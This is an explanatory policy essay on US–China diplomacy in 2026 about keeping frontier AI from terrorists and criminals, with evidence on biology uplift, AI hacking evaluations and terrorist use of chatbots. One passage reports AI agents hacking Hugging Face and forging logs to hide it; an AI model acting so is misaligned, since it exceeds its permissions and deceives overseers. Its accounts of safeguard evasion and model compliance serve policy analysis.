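# Preventing non-state misuse of AI as common ground for Washington and Beijing

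## How keeping AI from terrorists and criminals entered US–China talks

On 14 May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in Beijing for a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, said that the United States and China would begin talks on artificial intelligence (AI) and set up a protocol on best practices. The only purpose he gave for the protocol was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as Avcioglu (2026) reported for the Anadolu news agency.

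Washington and Beijing compete over AI, but a terrorist group that could make a pathogen, or a gang that could break into any bank, would endanger them both, so both have a reason to keep the most capable systems away from such groups. Officials and scholars in the two countries have based proposals on this shared interest. The idea reached the presidents' summits in 2026, but as far as published accounts show, it was not part of anything the two governments agreed there.

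A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government, here chiefly terrorists, criminal organisations and people who attack alone. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as distinct from harm that a system causes on its own. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the means already available, such as a search engine. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and its developer tries to stop it giving dangerous help with safeguards such as trained refusals, filters, account bans and limits on access. These safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, and anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. A malicious user can also choose whichever available model has the weakest safeguards, which is called safety arbitrage. This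 is the main reason one country's precautions are less effective if the other takes none.

American and Chinese officials had little contact on AI before 2026. They met to discuss it in Geneva in 2024. That November, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, a precedent that Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* cited two years later. Trump's first meeting with Xi in his second term, at Busan in 2025, was about other subjects. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) opens with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, retaliation against American chipmakers and access to China's market.

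### A protocol announced on television

Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had alarmed officials in the spring of 2026. It had exposed major security flaws in software, and banks and other companies were urgently repairing their networks. AsiaOne reported at the time of the summit that government officials had warned that criminal or terrorist organisations could exploit Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system. This partly explains why the news came from a finance minister. Bessent's department was already working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they patched their systems, and he intended to do the same with the regional and community banks.

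Bessent's reported remarks also suggest that the worry was narrow. He discussed banks, software and the next generation of models, but not biological and chemical weapons, which the wider argument also covers.

He left the protocol vague, including what it would mean to keep non-state actors from getting hold of a model. It could mean securing computers to stop thieves from copying the model's parameters, or building safeguards to stop a criminal with an ordinary account from using it in an attack. AsiaOne put it the second way, as keeping "bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Neither approach does much about an open-weight model, which anybody can download.

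He was much clearer about which country was ahead. He said the two sides could have "wholesome discussions" because the United States was in the lead, and he doubted that they would be talking at all if China led. In the same interview, he described putting American best practices and values into the models and then rolling those out to the world. Together, his remarks describe something closer to exporting an American standard than to negotiating as equals, which would be awkward to ask Beijing to sign.

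There is no sign that Beijing tied the talks to non-state actors. Its account of that day's meeting, as Avcioglu relayed it, emphasized Taiwan, which Xi called the most important issue between the two countries. Washington's own summary of the trip is more telling. The only time an American official expressly tied the talks to non-state actors was in the television interview. Three days later, the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). According to an agency report, Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, the list covers boards of trade and investment, rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases, beef, poultry, Iran and North Korea, but not AI.

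### The September agenda

By September the subject had come back, this time with a focus on cyberattacks. A Reuters story, published by The Jerusalem Post as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, cited two people briefed on plans for a mid-September dialogue, with Bessent leading for the United States. One said Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had also floated asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information that would help prevent such attacks.

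Of the ideas proposed since May, this one comes closest to Bessent's original aim. An AI company can see who is using its models and for what, at least when it runs them on its own machines, but a criminal it bans can move to another company the same day. Warnings between American and Chinese companies could close that gap. Because the companies would do the work, the idea also suited the US administration, which was urging the other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI.

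But the proposal as reported covered a kind of attack, whoever carried it out. A cyberattack that uses AI may come from a criminal gang, an intelligence service or a runaway program, and laboratories would have to establish who or what carried it out, and for whom (a process called attribution), before they knew whom to warn. Rivals also have obvious reasons not to disclose security flaws in their products, especially since Washington wanted to use the same meeting to raise its accusation that Chinese firms copy American models.

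The evidence for the proposal is also thin, since it comes from one anonymous source. A White House official told Reuters that no AI meeting was planned for mid-September, and the Chinese ministries that Reuters contacted did not immediately respond.

What people meant by an AI danger had meanwhile changed in July, when nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks by forging logs. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI and outside researchers published their findings in late August, shortly before the Reuters story. Reuters presented the incident as adding urgency to the talks, and Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told its reporters that it was "now or never". It is hard to say how far the incident shaped the American agenda, because it was journalists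 and analysts who drew the link, but the timing and the vocabulary that followed are consistent with it.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident belonged to a leading American laboratory and, according to the published account, acted on their own. This poses a problem for the May protocol because the incident was not a case of misuse, and no terrorist or criminal gained access to anything. Addressing this kind of danger requires better control of AI systems and prompt notice to the other side when control fails, since keeping models away from bad actors does not help.

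Bessent's own language moved in that direction before the talks. In a statement to Curi and Caputo (2026), reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, he spoke of avoiding "shared risks" and a "bifurcation of our two systems", and he expected to cover both open- and closed-weight models. Shared risks can include terrorists, but he did not mention them. That week, the Chinese Foreign Ministry called for open and inclusive development of AI "for good and for all" and warned against "fear-mongering", a reply to American companies that wanted to slow down.

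Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. The official Chinese news agency, Xinhua, reported much more briefly that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted the next day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. The two sides had kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

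This was the countries' first AI dialogue of Trump's second term, as Reuters had described it. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called it their first without that qualifier, which is inaccurate.

### Washington: a channel for "incidents"

Four days later Xi was at the White House, and this time AI did get into the written results. The administration published them late on 25 September as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its main lines on AI. The two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in order "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The next exchange would take place by November. And they agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel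 for SI incidents". (Super intelligence, or SI, is the administration's term for what nearly everyone else calls AI. Trump prefers it because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House said that he and Xi had agreed to use it.)

The quoted lines on AI do not mention non-state actors, but the same document does mention them under drugs. In the part reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the United States urges tighter Chinese controls on chemicals that reach "dangerous narcoterrorists in North America". The drafters were willing to name criminals as a common problem in a summit document when they had a specific request to make about them, so diplomatic manners do not explain the omission from the lines on AI.

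Nobody explained what would count as an "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which events would warrant use of the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A terrorist's use of a chatbot to plan an attack might qualify, and so might a swarm of AI agents breaking into a foreign company. The second is the more natural reading of "SI incident" two months after the Hugging Face incident.

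The Chinese side did not immediately comment, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, but it confirmed the main points a day later. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the agreement on a channel for AI-related incidents to both governments. This makes the channel the firmest result of the year's talks on AI. At the summit, Xi himself emphasized a different point, that the technology must develop under human control. According to the full headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), he pressed for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. Xi's theme carried over into the autumn.

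### Shenzhen: humans in command

On 10 November, Bessent gave a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations to prepare for the presidents' third meeting of the year. The speech contains his fullest reported account of the new dialogue's purpose. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also expected them to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

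The May interview also used the phrase "best practices", but there the practices were meant to keep models from non-state actors. In November they were for testing models and keeping humans in charge, and the reported passages don't mention terrorists or criminals. The new aim could still include the old one, since testing before release is how a developer finds out whether a model would help someone attack a bank or culture a virus. Bessent may have had that in mind, but developers also test whether models deceive their operators or act without permission, and he did not say which kind of testing he meant.

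The presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The mood was warm, even though three days earlier Washington had tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures.

The two governments then gave different accounts of what their leaders had agreed on AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. In the same interview, which Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models in use in cyberattacks, so the threat he described was China's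 models and no longer an enemy the two countries shared. In Xinhua's account, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should jointly head off the security risks of AI and keep the technology "under human control". That statement is broad enough to include the agreement Bessent described, but does not imply it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz.

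VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance.

Trump also told reporters that day, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails," but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had been rejecting guardrails since the summer, so this was a real change of tone. Chinese state media reported the remark approvingly. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes the economist Cui Fan, who thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks jointly while it keeps its technological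 advantage. Bessent had said something similar in May.

By November, the incident channel seemed to have become less definite. The White House had written in September that the two countries agreed to establish it. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle" to explore a notification mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear. The newspaper may just have chosen its words more carefully than the White House. No one had reported a working channel.

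### What is in writing

The year's announcements on AI differ a great deal in how much stands behind them.

| Announcement | Who made it | Chinese account | Non-state actors named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on best practices (14 May) | Bessent, television interview | Reported readout stresses Taiwan | Yes |
| Laboratories police themselves and share attack information (September) | One unnamed source, through Reuters | No immediate response from ministries | No |
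| SI Dialogue and incident channel (25 September) | White House fact sheet | Confirms a channel for AI incidents | No |
| Exchange on testing before release (10 November) | Bessent, prepared speech, as an expectation | Readout from Shenzhen speaks of managing AI safety risks in general | No |
| Humans in major military decisions (20 November) | Bessent, television interview | AI should stay "under human control"; nothing on military limits | No |
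| "Joint guardrails" (20 November) | Trump, press conference | State media report his remarks | No |

Only the third row is supported by both a published text from Washington and a matching statement from Beijing. The Washington text commits the two governments to talk and to set up a line of communication, but it does not require either to do anything about terrorists or criminals.

The other subjects seem more likely to have displaced non-state actors than to have absorbed them. Both governments now mention human control, which is in one sense close to the opposite of the subject Bessent raised in May. It is a requirement for AI systems and the people who build and command them, and a terrorist who uses an AI system to make a weapon already has it under human control. The channel for incidents could still cover non-state actors, however. Nothing in the wording would stop an American official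 from using it to warn Beijing that a criminal group was planning an attack with a Chinese model, and Bessent's phrase "common threats" leaves room for such a warning.

The shift also has a mundane explanation. Xi was already using the phrase "human control", so American officials could claim agreement on it. The reported Chinese accounts of these meetings contain no similar sentence about terrorists and AI that the officials could cite.

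As of 3 December, the presidents were next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami later that month, their fourth meeting of the year. Military talks give some idea of the pace to expect. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), defence officials met for two days in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications, and the two militaries met again in Shanghai later that month to discuss avoiding unsafe encounters. Their memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing had disclosed after the September summit, was moving slowly amid differing views inside the US administration. Those talks at least had a defined subject and standing working groups, whereas the two governments had yet to define an AI incident. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether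 the leaders' earlier agreements turned into working arrangements.

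## What terrorists and criminals have done with AI so far

When Bessent proposed the protocol in May, he assumed that non-state actors could do serious damage with the most capable models. The evidence for this comes from what terrorists and criminals have already done, from tests of what models can do, and from forecasts. These three kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. The record of actual misuse is thinnest for the weapons that worry governments most. Terrorists have used chatbots to plan attacks with guns and explosives, but nearly all the evidence on biological weapons comes from experiments and developers' own tests. Models have also shown far more hacking skill in tests than most recorded crimes have involved.

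### Biology and chemistry

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Massachusetts ran what they call the largest trial of whether chatbots help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

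Participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using chatbots, but no biology teaching. They had to work out which materials to ask for and how to carry out five tasks. Three of these (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed a core sequence that stands in for building a virus from its known genetic code.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The AI group did finish the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

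Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, where 1 means no effect, so the data are compatible with anything from a mild hindrance to a considerable help. Under their model, the probability that AI helped at all is about 85%.

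Chatbots may still be of some use to a beginner despite this result. The trial's designers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. So few people did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result does give some confidence that the models of that summer did not make beginners several times more likely to succeed.

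The participants' chat logs help explain why. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and beginners can't easily spot such errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot. Models outscore experts on written biology tests, but researchers have done little work on whether this helps people in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on this point.

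The trial's main limitation now is its age. The newest models in it were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out while it was running, and developers have released several generations since. Later systems may well make fewer of the mistakes that held the participants back. The conditions were also artificial. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and supplies, which the trial provided, but could study at night, which the rules forbade. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

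Anthropic's findings about its 2026 models are more worrying. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to a summary in the online notes *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, says a model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon.

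In June 2026 Anthropic published its safety findings on Claude Mythos 5 in *Claude Fable 5*. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called the latter "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 between the same two thresholds. It later found that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2. MCNAIR noted that this conclusion relies on evaluations that take a great deal of human work.

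The CB-1 definition describes roughly the kind of people Hong and colleagues recruited, so the two findings seem to contradict each other. The most likely explanation is that models improved in the year between them. But Anthropic's wording is also precautionary, since a company can treat a model as dangerous and apply the matching safeguards without having shown that beginners would succeed with it. Settling the matter would take a similar trial with current models. Neither the original trial nor Anthropic's tests involved actual terrorists.

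### Hacking

A hacker does not have the problem that defeated most of the trial's participants, because the model can do the work itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures how far models get through a simulated 32-step network attack. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports a joint evaluation by the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got to step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems got to 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. The testers used the version that Moonshot runs on its own service. The company released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model on 27 July.

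American developers report similar progress. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which had led OpenAI to strengthen its protections before release. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Hugging Face incident in July had already shown that AI agents could break into a real company, though no criminal was behind it.

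Criminals have mostly been less ambitious. Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas studied how the criminal underground was adopting AI and compared this with the claims of security companies, which have products to sell. They found that hackers were mostly using tools such as ChatGPT to write spam and generate nude images, according to CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime*. Their paper, published in March 2026, describes early habits, so it is weak evidence of what criminals will do with models as capable as Astra.

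In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a case of extortion carried out with a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software by itself. Other criminals use AI to defraud people. Anthropic also reported a more elaborate espionage campaign that year, but blamed it on a state. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand expects the public to have access within months to models that make hacking much easier. If that is right, people without the skills of an organised gang will be able to carry out the same kinds of attack.

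American negotiators' fear of criminal hacking with AI rests mainly on measured capabilities and forecasts. That is a reasonable basis for policy, since the aim is to prevent the first big robbery. But they can offer few examples if an official in Beijing asks for them.

### Terrorist groups and their supporters

The record of terrorists using AI is much longer. Supporters of the Islamic State began experimenting with it around 2023, mostly to make propaganda images, according to Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*. In August 2023, a media outlet sympathetic to the group published advice on using ChatGPT safely. After the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter, which started an argument over whether the faithful could use technology trained on unbelievers' data. Supporters blurred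 the presenter's face in later videos, apparently because of a religious ban on making images of living beings. They have also used chatbots for translation. In February 2024, an al-Qaeda media group announced a workshop on AI, according to ADF Magazine.

Official encouragement came later. In June 2025 the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan declared in its magazine that using AI was a personal religious duty, then withdrew the claim as a mistake. Much of the practical advice was banal, such as asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI had brought the group a larger audience or more recruits.

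Some supporters want to use AI for more than propaganda. Broekaert and Clarke saw users of one Islamic State forum discussing using chatbots for help with explosives and cyberattacks, but could not tell whether any had succeeded. In April 2025 Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old in Vienna who had asked ChatGPT about making and storing explosives. They found violent fantasies in his chats but no imminent plot. Researchers told DW that extremists also trade prompts on Telegram and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

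The most detailed account of an armed group's use of AI comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, some of them several times, and HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports what they told her. Both main factions used chatbots to identify captured military equipment, repair weapons, improve bombs and review attacks. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists brought laptops to one faction's camps to train selected commanders. Both factions set up special units to manage the accounts and paid subscriptions, and ordinary fighters generally had to send their questions up the chain of command. One man recalled a mission on which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and said AI helped them learn that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

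The men were speaking from memory and could not know how their attacks would have gone without the chatbots. Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Some of the men said they were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI was conventional. Still, the group evidently finds the tools useful, since it pays for subscriptions and takes people off other work to use them.

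In a wider count, Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI provided practical help. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, but the victims might still have died if the attackers had used a search engine instead.

Most specialists think AI speeds up what terrorists already do. Hadley said in 2025 that they were using it "to accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities", according to ADF Magazine. Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian take a similar view in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and a group with little money and few engineers has good reason to keep using weapons that work. Broekaert and Clarke expect AI to make the most likely kinds of attack only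 moderately worse, though they add that small gains can accumulate.

Hadley has since drawn a more alarming conclusion from the same premises. He argues that if terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple and reliable, an open-weight model without safeguards should suit them very well, because nobody can see what they ask it or cut them off. He seems right that the secrecy would appeal to them, but his argument doesn't show that the model would let them do anything new.

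The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Juelich thinks that earlier researchers badly underestimated how widely terrorists use AI, partly because they looked at what was visible online, which is mostly propaganda. Juelich could be right about how much terrorists use AI even if the resulting attacks are of a familiar kind. Preventing faster or better-planned bombings is still a reason to cooperate, but a different one from preventing attacks with engineered pathogens.

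### How readily models help

A model that could help a terrorist may still refuse to. Tech Against Terrorism tested how often models comply by grading nearly 2,500 answers from 27 of them. It judged that about a third of the answers gave real help towards making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, compared with what a competent person could find on the web in a similar time. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about matters such as avoiding detection, so developers seem to have prepared mainly for the obvious requests.

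Most of the models were open-weight, some were small, and the testers included two whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, which raises the headline average. But the testers asked each question only once, and a determined user would try again.

The ranking is more relevant to Washington and Beijing than the average, because a model's nationality was a poor guide to how it would behave. The safest models were Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, with MiniMax, from China, close behind. Juelich's interviewees were not particular about nationality either, and named five American products (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI) and one Chinese one, DeepSeek. If only one country had tightened its safeguards, they would have had plenty of opportunity to switch to less strict models from elsewhere.

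Developers nevertheless concentrate on rarer dangers. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) points out that the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat terrorism as a separate category. OpenAI's does mention terrorists as possible users of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Heath runs a company that works on AI testing, so he has an interest in more testing, but the omission also matters for diplomacy. A protocol copied from these frameworks would cover a terrorist who wanted a pathogen but might miss the terrorists in Nigeria who wanted a better bomb. Limiting access to the newest models would not have stopped them, because they managed with the chatbots of 2023 to 2025.

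### Targets and victims in the two countries

The Islamic State is hostile to both countries, but there is much more published evidence of harm to the United States. A man inspired by the group drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, after using smart glasses to scout the area. The Atlantic Council counts another plot and two more attacks in early 2026 by men who had consumed the group's media. These cases show that Americans remain targets, but not that a chatbot helped plan any of the attacks.

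The Islamic State has also long targeted China with propaganda, and CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal from West Point, has published an article on that history. The branch that told its supporters to use AI operates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which both border China, so Beijing has reason to worry about what the branch learns to do. But this propaganda is not evidence of AI-assisted attacks, and the open literature has few details of plots or losses inside China, perhaps because there have been fewer cases or because less is disclosed.

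Fraud is the clearest case of harm to ordinary people in both countries, because scam compounds in Southeast Asia take money from Chinese and American victims. Bessent did not mention fraud when he explained the protocol in May.

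## The argument that both governments gain from denying these capabilities

Two rivals that face the same enemy may still have no reason to work together, because each could defend itself separately. Supporters of cooperation therefore have to show that neither country can protect itself alone against the misuse of AI, and that protecting both would require neither government to give up much.

In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States and China could coordinate on preventing non-state misuse of AI while they continue to compete. He wrote the paper for a regular dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It is a Track II dialogue, meaning that the participants are scholars and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Three other participants, the American Michael O'Hanlon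 and the Chinese scholars Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, broadly agree in published replies. Their case, and similar ones by other people, rest on four premises.

### The premises

Few people dispute that both countries are targets. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, warns that terrorist organisations could use AI against either of them, for instance to paralyse infrastructure or build new biological weapons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who doubts that Beijing would make and keep serious promises on AI safety, also thinks a biological weapon that a non-state group made with AI could be catastrophic for both countries, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

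An attack on one country could also hurt the other. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two scholars who compare the global effects of a cyberattack on China's factories to those of the COVID pandemic. Chan adds that an attacker might disguise an attack on one country as the work of the other. A small group could then set off a crisis between the two governments that it could not cause by force.

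The next premise is that most leading models come from the United States and China. Chan says the "vast majority" do, and that the most powerful computing clusters are concentrated there too. The two governments therefore have authority over most of the companies whose safeguards matter. The premise is strongest for attacks that need the most capable models. The chatbots of 2023 to 2025 were enough for Boko Haram, and a group that needs nothing more advanced has more suppliers to choose from.

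Supporters also assume that malicious users will switch to whichever models have the weakest safeguards, so they think neither country can protect itself alone. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. But the differences in safeguards are partly between companies rather than just between countries, since MiniMax, also Chinese, came close to the top in Tech Against Terrorism's ranking.

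The last premise is that denying these capabilities to third parties takes little power away from either government. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this point in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like*. The two countries may be using malware against each other, he said, but "they don't want random people on the street doing it". A government that wants to hack its rival has its own programmers and can keep a model without safeguards for their use, so it loses nothing when a commercial chatbot refuses to help a stranger.

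A government may even gain from denying these capabilities to non-state groups. CISS, the Tsinghua centre that takes part in the dialogue with Brookings, has described a worry that small groups could acquire biological capabilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories. Governments that have such laboratories have an interest in keeping those capabilities restricted to them.

Even so, safeguards sometimes refuse legitimate users, and testing takes time that a company could spend on its next model. Qi accepts restrictions only if they target clearly defined dangers and leave lawful development alone, which suggests he expects some proposals not to meet these conditions.

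### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous request succeeds 1% of the time on Country A's models and 10% of the time on Country B's. A user who is free to choose will use B's, so the weaker safeguards determine his chance of success.

| Safeguards | Success on A's models | Success on B's models | Chance for a user free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| A tightens alone | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
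| Both accept a shared floor | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If only Country A makes its models ten times as safe, this user's chance of success stays the same. A shared minimum standard, under which no model in either country lets more than 1% of such requests succeed, cuts that chance tenfold.

All of that improvement comes from B, however, since A was already at 1% and does not have to do anything. B could get the same result by tightening its safeguards on its own. A therefore has a reason to care about B's models, but the arithmetic doesn't show why B would need an agreement to improve them.

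The example assumes that the user can get an account in either country, knows which models are laxer, and would find a successful request equally useful with either country's models. In practice the laxer model may be less capable. Kimi K3, whose safeguards let it try to write exploits, was worse at hacking than the best American systems, so a criminal would have to weigh how readily a model complies against how capable it is.

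The user also asks only once, but real attackers have no reason to stop there. If he gets ten independent tries, the shared floor cuts his chance of success from about 65% to just under 10%. With a hundred tries, it cuts his chance only from near certainty to about 63%. A floor is much more useful against a persistent user if companies also detect and ban him.

The argument's weakest assumption is that a would-be attacker has no third source. If he can use a model from another country, or one he has already downloaded, and it still lets 10% of harmful requests succeed, his chance of success stays at 10% whatever Washington and Beijing agree.

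### Why supporters think this is the easiest item

On most of the AI agenda, one government's gain in security is the other's loss. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua makes this point about military AI. He considers nuclear weapons and other strategic systems too sensitive for much openness in the near term, but sees considerably more room for cooperation on non-military risks, including help for terrorist organisations (*How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, 2026). In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Hass and Chan likewise expect neither side to accept binding limits on its military use of AI.

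Chips are harder still, because American export controls are meant to hold China back, which cannot be a common goal. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, would leave chips to the economic talks. Kimmel also writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Beijing may see a deal to limit AI development as a covert way to contain China. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely".

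Keeping AI from terrorists does not require either country to fall behind the other. Zheng says this makes the subject easier than military or economic affairs, because the two governments would be restricting outsiders rather than each other.

The idea is older than the 2026 summits. The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio* (2024) recommended beginning with chemical and biological weapons because talks on nuclear arms might be difficult. Both countries already had a record to build on. The United States had finished destroying its old chemical weapons, and China, a victim of chemical and biological attacks in the Second World War, had let in international inspectors hundreds of times.

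That first dialogue, in Geneva, went badly despite its promising subject. Ryan Hass of Brookings called it "shambolic" in *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), a conversation with R. David Edelman, who also took part in the dialogue with Tsinghua. Hass explained that the two sides had arrived in Geneva with different expectations about the agenda.

People often call this sort of issue "low-hanging fruit", but a US–China statement on AI that was described the same way took more than a year to agree. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, said he expected any agreement with China to be low-hanging fruit, and suggested a promise not to let AI control nuclear weapons. Sullivan, who helped to negotiate that promise, later wrote that with the Chinese government "there is no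 such thing as low-hanging fruit". The negotiations took so long partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and Beijing did not want to be seen to differ from it.

The nearest equivalent for misuse comes from Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls misuse by non-state actors "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation". But she calls the effects of AI on children, jobs and education the easiest area, which she thinks may also be the least politically sensitive. She may mean that misuse offers the best combination of importance and feasibility.

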